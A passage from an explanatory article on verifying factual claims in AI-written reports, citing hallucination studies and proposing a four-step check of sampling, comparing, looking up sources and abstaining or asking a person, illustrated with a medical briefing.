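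Without that instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 27B, which come from different developers, each filled in the missing field on 30 of 36 pages, so both must have done so on at least 24 of the same pages (30 + 30 − 36). They may not have written the same thing each time, but a match is likely on a page with one obvious decoy. With the instruction, they did so on only six and seven pages. Earn an Honest Dollar is a small marketplace for AI services, and it ran each model only once, so the ranking of individual models means little. The effect of the instruction is much clearer, since every model improved.

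Earlier text in a conversation is also a shared source of error. In HalluHard, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in its later answers, which is another reason to show a reviewer instance only the claim it has to check.

A check also fails if it isn't run, and models that decide for themselves whether to search may all skip the search on a question they are all confident about. The evidence on how often this happens is indirect. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about obscure but real papers and artworks, and about invented ones. The models tended to decline the questions about invented items but guess about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure paper leaves just enough trace in the training data for models to guess rather than decline. If the same familiarity determines when models search, they will skip the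 search on many of the questions where they need it.

Searching only when instances disagree has a similar weakness. It would miss the wrong answers that GPT-5 and the other models repeated in the two-run check by Kalai and colleagues.

### A practical sequence for one report

Suppose someone has asked a model for a briefing on a medical treatment. It contains 20 factual claims, and five of them, such as the dose and the main side effect, would affect a decision. A reasonable way to check it is as follows:

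1. **Sample.** Turn the important claims into open questions, such as "What is the usual starting dose?", and put each one to two or three new instances that have not seen the briefing. If possible, use a model from another developer for one of them.
2. **Compare.** Mark every claim on which the answers differ from each other or from the briefing.
3. **Look up.** Check the marked claims, and check all five important claims even if every instance agrees. Open the cited source and find the passage that supports the claim. Look up package names in a registry, and run code or calculations.
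4. **Abstain or ask a person.** Remove any claim that still has no support, label it as unconfirmed, or give it to someone who knows the subject.

The third step should include claims that the instances agree on, because comparing instances misses too many errors. On 100 SimpleQA questions, GPT-5 gave 93 answers, 44 of them wrong. Its two runs disagreed on 37 of the 93, and 30 of those 37 were wrong. Looking up only those 37 would find 30 of the 44 errors, and finding the other 14 would take another 56 lookups. The extra lookups may not be worth the trouble for a list of trivia, but they clearly are for a drug dose.

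The third step is also necessary when a claim has a citation. When Claude Opus 4.5 answered HalluHard's research questions with search, its sources supported about 70% of its cited claims. If five important claims each had an independent 70% chance of being supported, all five would be supported only about 17% of the time. A briefing on a well-documented treatment should do better, because HalluHard's questions are unusually hard.

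Sampling is inexpensive here because the instances answer short questions instead of rewriting the briefing, and automated lookups also cost little. HalluHard's judge checked about 120 claims with about $0.11 of web searches, or roughly a tenth of a cent per claim, plus the cost of running GPT-5-mini. OpenAI's own search agent took about as long for the same job and cost about three times as much.

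People are much slower. The two students needed around ten hours for those claims, or about five minutes each, because they had to understand the papers first. At that pace, reading the sources for five claims would take about 25 minutes, and for all 20 claims more than an hour and a half. A user who doesn't have that long could let an automated judge read every source and personally check only the most important claims and those the judge rejects. This saves time, but the user will miss some unsupported claims that the judge approves.

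Researchers have tested some steps in this sequence together. Kalai and colleagues combined sampling, comparing and abstaining. Chen used disagreement among samples to decide when to consult a stronger model, though not an outside source. Pavlíček and colleagues took a vote among five instances that had all read the same fixed evidence. HalluHard's judge searches, reads and gives a verdict, but the researchers used it to grade answers, not to correct them.

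None of these experiments combined all four steps, so they don't show how much error the full sequence removes. Multiplying the separate success rates would overstate it. The instances are more likely to all be wrong about an obscure claim, and its source is also more likely to be hard to find or available only as a PDF. The claims that pass the comparison are therefore probably harder than average to look up.
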